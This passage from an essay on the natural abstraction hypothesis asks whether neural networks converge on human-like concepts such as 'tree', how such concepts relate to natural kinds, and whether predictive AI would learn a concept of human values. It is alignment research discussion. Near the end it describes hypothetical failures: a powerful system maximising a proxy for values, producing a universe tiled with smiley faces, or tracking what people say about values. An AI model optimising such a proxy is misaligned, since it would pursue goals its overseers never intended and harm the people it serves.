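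A commenter on the 2026 essay doubted that the two hypotheses differ much, because the pressures to predict well and use resources efficiently are almost universal. The commenter added that the natural abstraction hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting if learners also need the same architecture or kind of data to converge. Fort and colleagues' result suggests that learners need more than those two pressures to form some human-like boundaries.

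Even the gas, the hypothesis's best case, involves choices by the observer. To calculate a gas's entropy, physicists divide its possible states into cells, and the result depends on the cells' size. Temperature also has no single physical basis, since it can't mean the same thing for a gas of molecules and for radiation. Different physical theories work at different scales, and they don't always combine smoothly into one description. A learner trained on galaxies or proteins might therefore develop categories with no everyday counterpart, and the agreement between networks trained on human photographs is little evidence of what such a learner would do.

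These objections limit the scope of the hypothesis more than they weaken the example. Observers who divide a gas into different large regions still measure the same temperature. Similarly, learners that see the world at a human scale could converge on "tree" even if the category is useless at other scales.

### Natural kinds

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it exists independently of human goals. The chemical elements are a standard example. Freiesleben reviews several attempts to relate networks' concepts to natural kinds. Drawing partly on Bau and colleagues' work, López-Rubio argues that classifiers and generators learn natural categories of objects without human supervision. Buckner suggests that we could learn about natural kinds from predictive patterns that networks use and people don't. Boge thinks that networks learn only proxies, which support the same inferences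 as a concept in some contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. A unit that detects snowy conifers and helps to identify ski resorts would fit Boge's description.

Freiesleben himself is doubtful, because human concepts might be social conventions rather than natural kinds. He also suspects that there are many more useful predictive concepts that people don't use than ones they do. Finding a human concept in a network doesn't show that it is a natural kind, since a network can also learn a convention because it is predictive. For example, "weed" groups plants mainly by whether gardeners want them, but a language model needs the concept to predict what gardeners write.

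Wentworth's hypothesis requires only that "tree" summarises what matters at a distance. A category can do this without having a place in any fundamental science, so trees don't need to be a natural kind. They are a poor candidate for one, since they don't share a single line of descent and have no clear definition.

### From trees to human values

Wentworth used trees to introduce the question of whether an AI system trained only to predict would form a concept of human values that people could then train it to follow. He reasoned that "human" is a natural abstraction like "tree", and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. In 2020 he estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

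He later wrote that almost all readers had missed the distinction between the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, and the values themselves. He was fairly confident that the things are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values, which vary more between cultures than the category "tree" does. In another comment he said that the 70% had referred to the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. The essay applies the figure to human values, so this narrows the claim considerably. The evidence about tree units is relevant only to the narrower claim, because a network could have excellent concepts of trees and people without any simple representation of what people want.

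Donald Hobson objected that a network's apparent concept of values might match the real one only within the training data. In that data, human values go together with smiles, dopamine, money in bank accounts and presses of a reward button, so a unit that tracked any of these could look like a unit for values. The difference would matter once a powerful system tried to maximise what the unit tracks. Hobson imagined a universe tiled with tiny smiley faces as a result. Researchers can use lawns and bare branches to test whether a unit tracks trees or just green things, but agreed test cases for values are much harder to find.

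Wentworth worried more about training a system to act on the right natural abstraction than about the abstractions breaking down outside the training data, which he did not expect. Chris Leong pointed out that a good predictor would also have concepts of what various groups say about values. If the training data consisted of people's statements, these concepts would fit it better than the values themselves would. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the approach to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was right. He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the system had a simple embedding of human values, and at about 10% overall.

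*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* extends the worry to language models' concept of "good". It might match the human concept in a very large number of cases and still differ in those that strong optimisation would find, as with the apple and the toaster. One commenter suggested that human moral ideas come from our evolution as social primates, so all human cultures might share them while an intelligent species descended from social insects might not. A language model could still learn these ideas from human writing, but its agreement with us would then depend on its training data.
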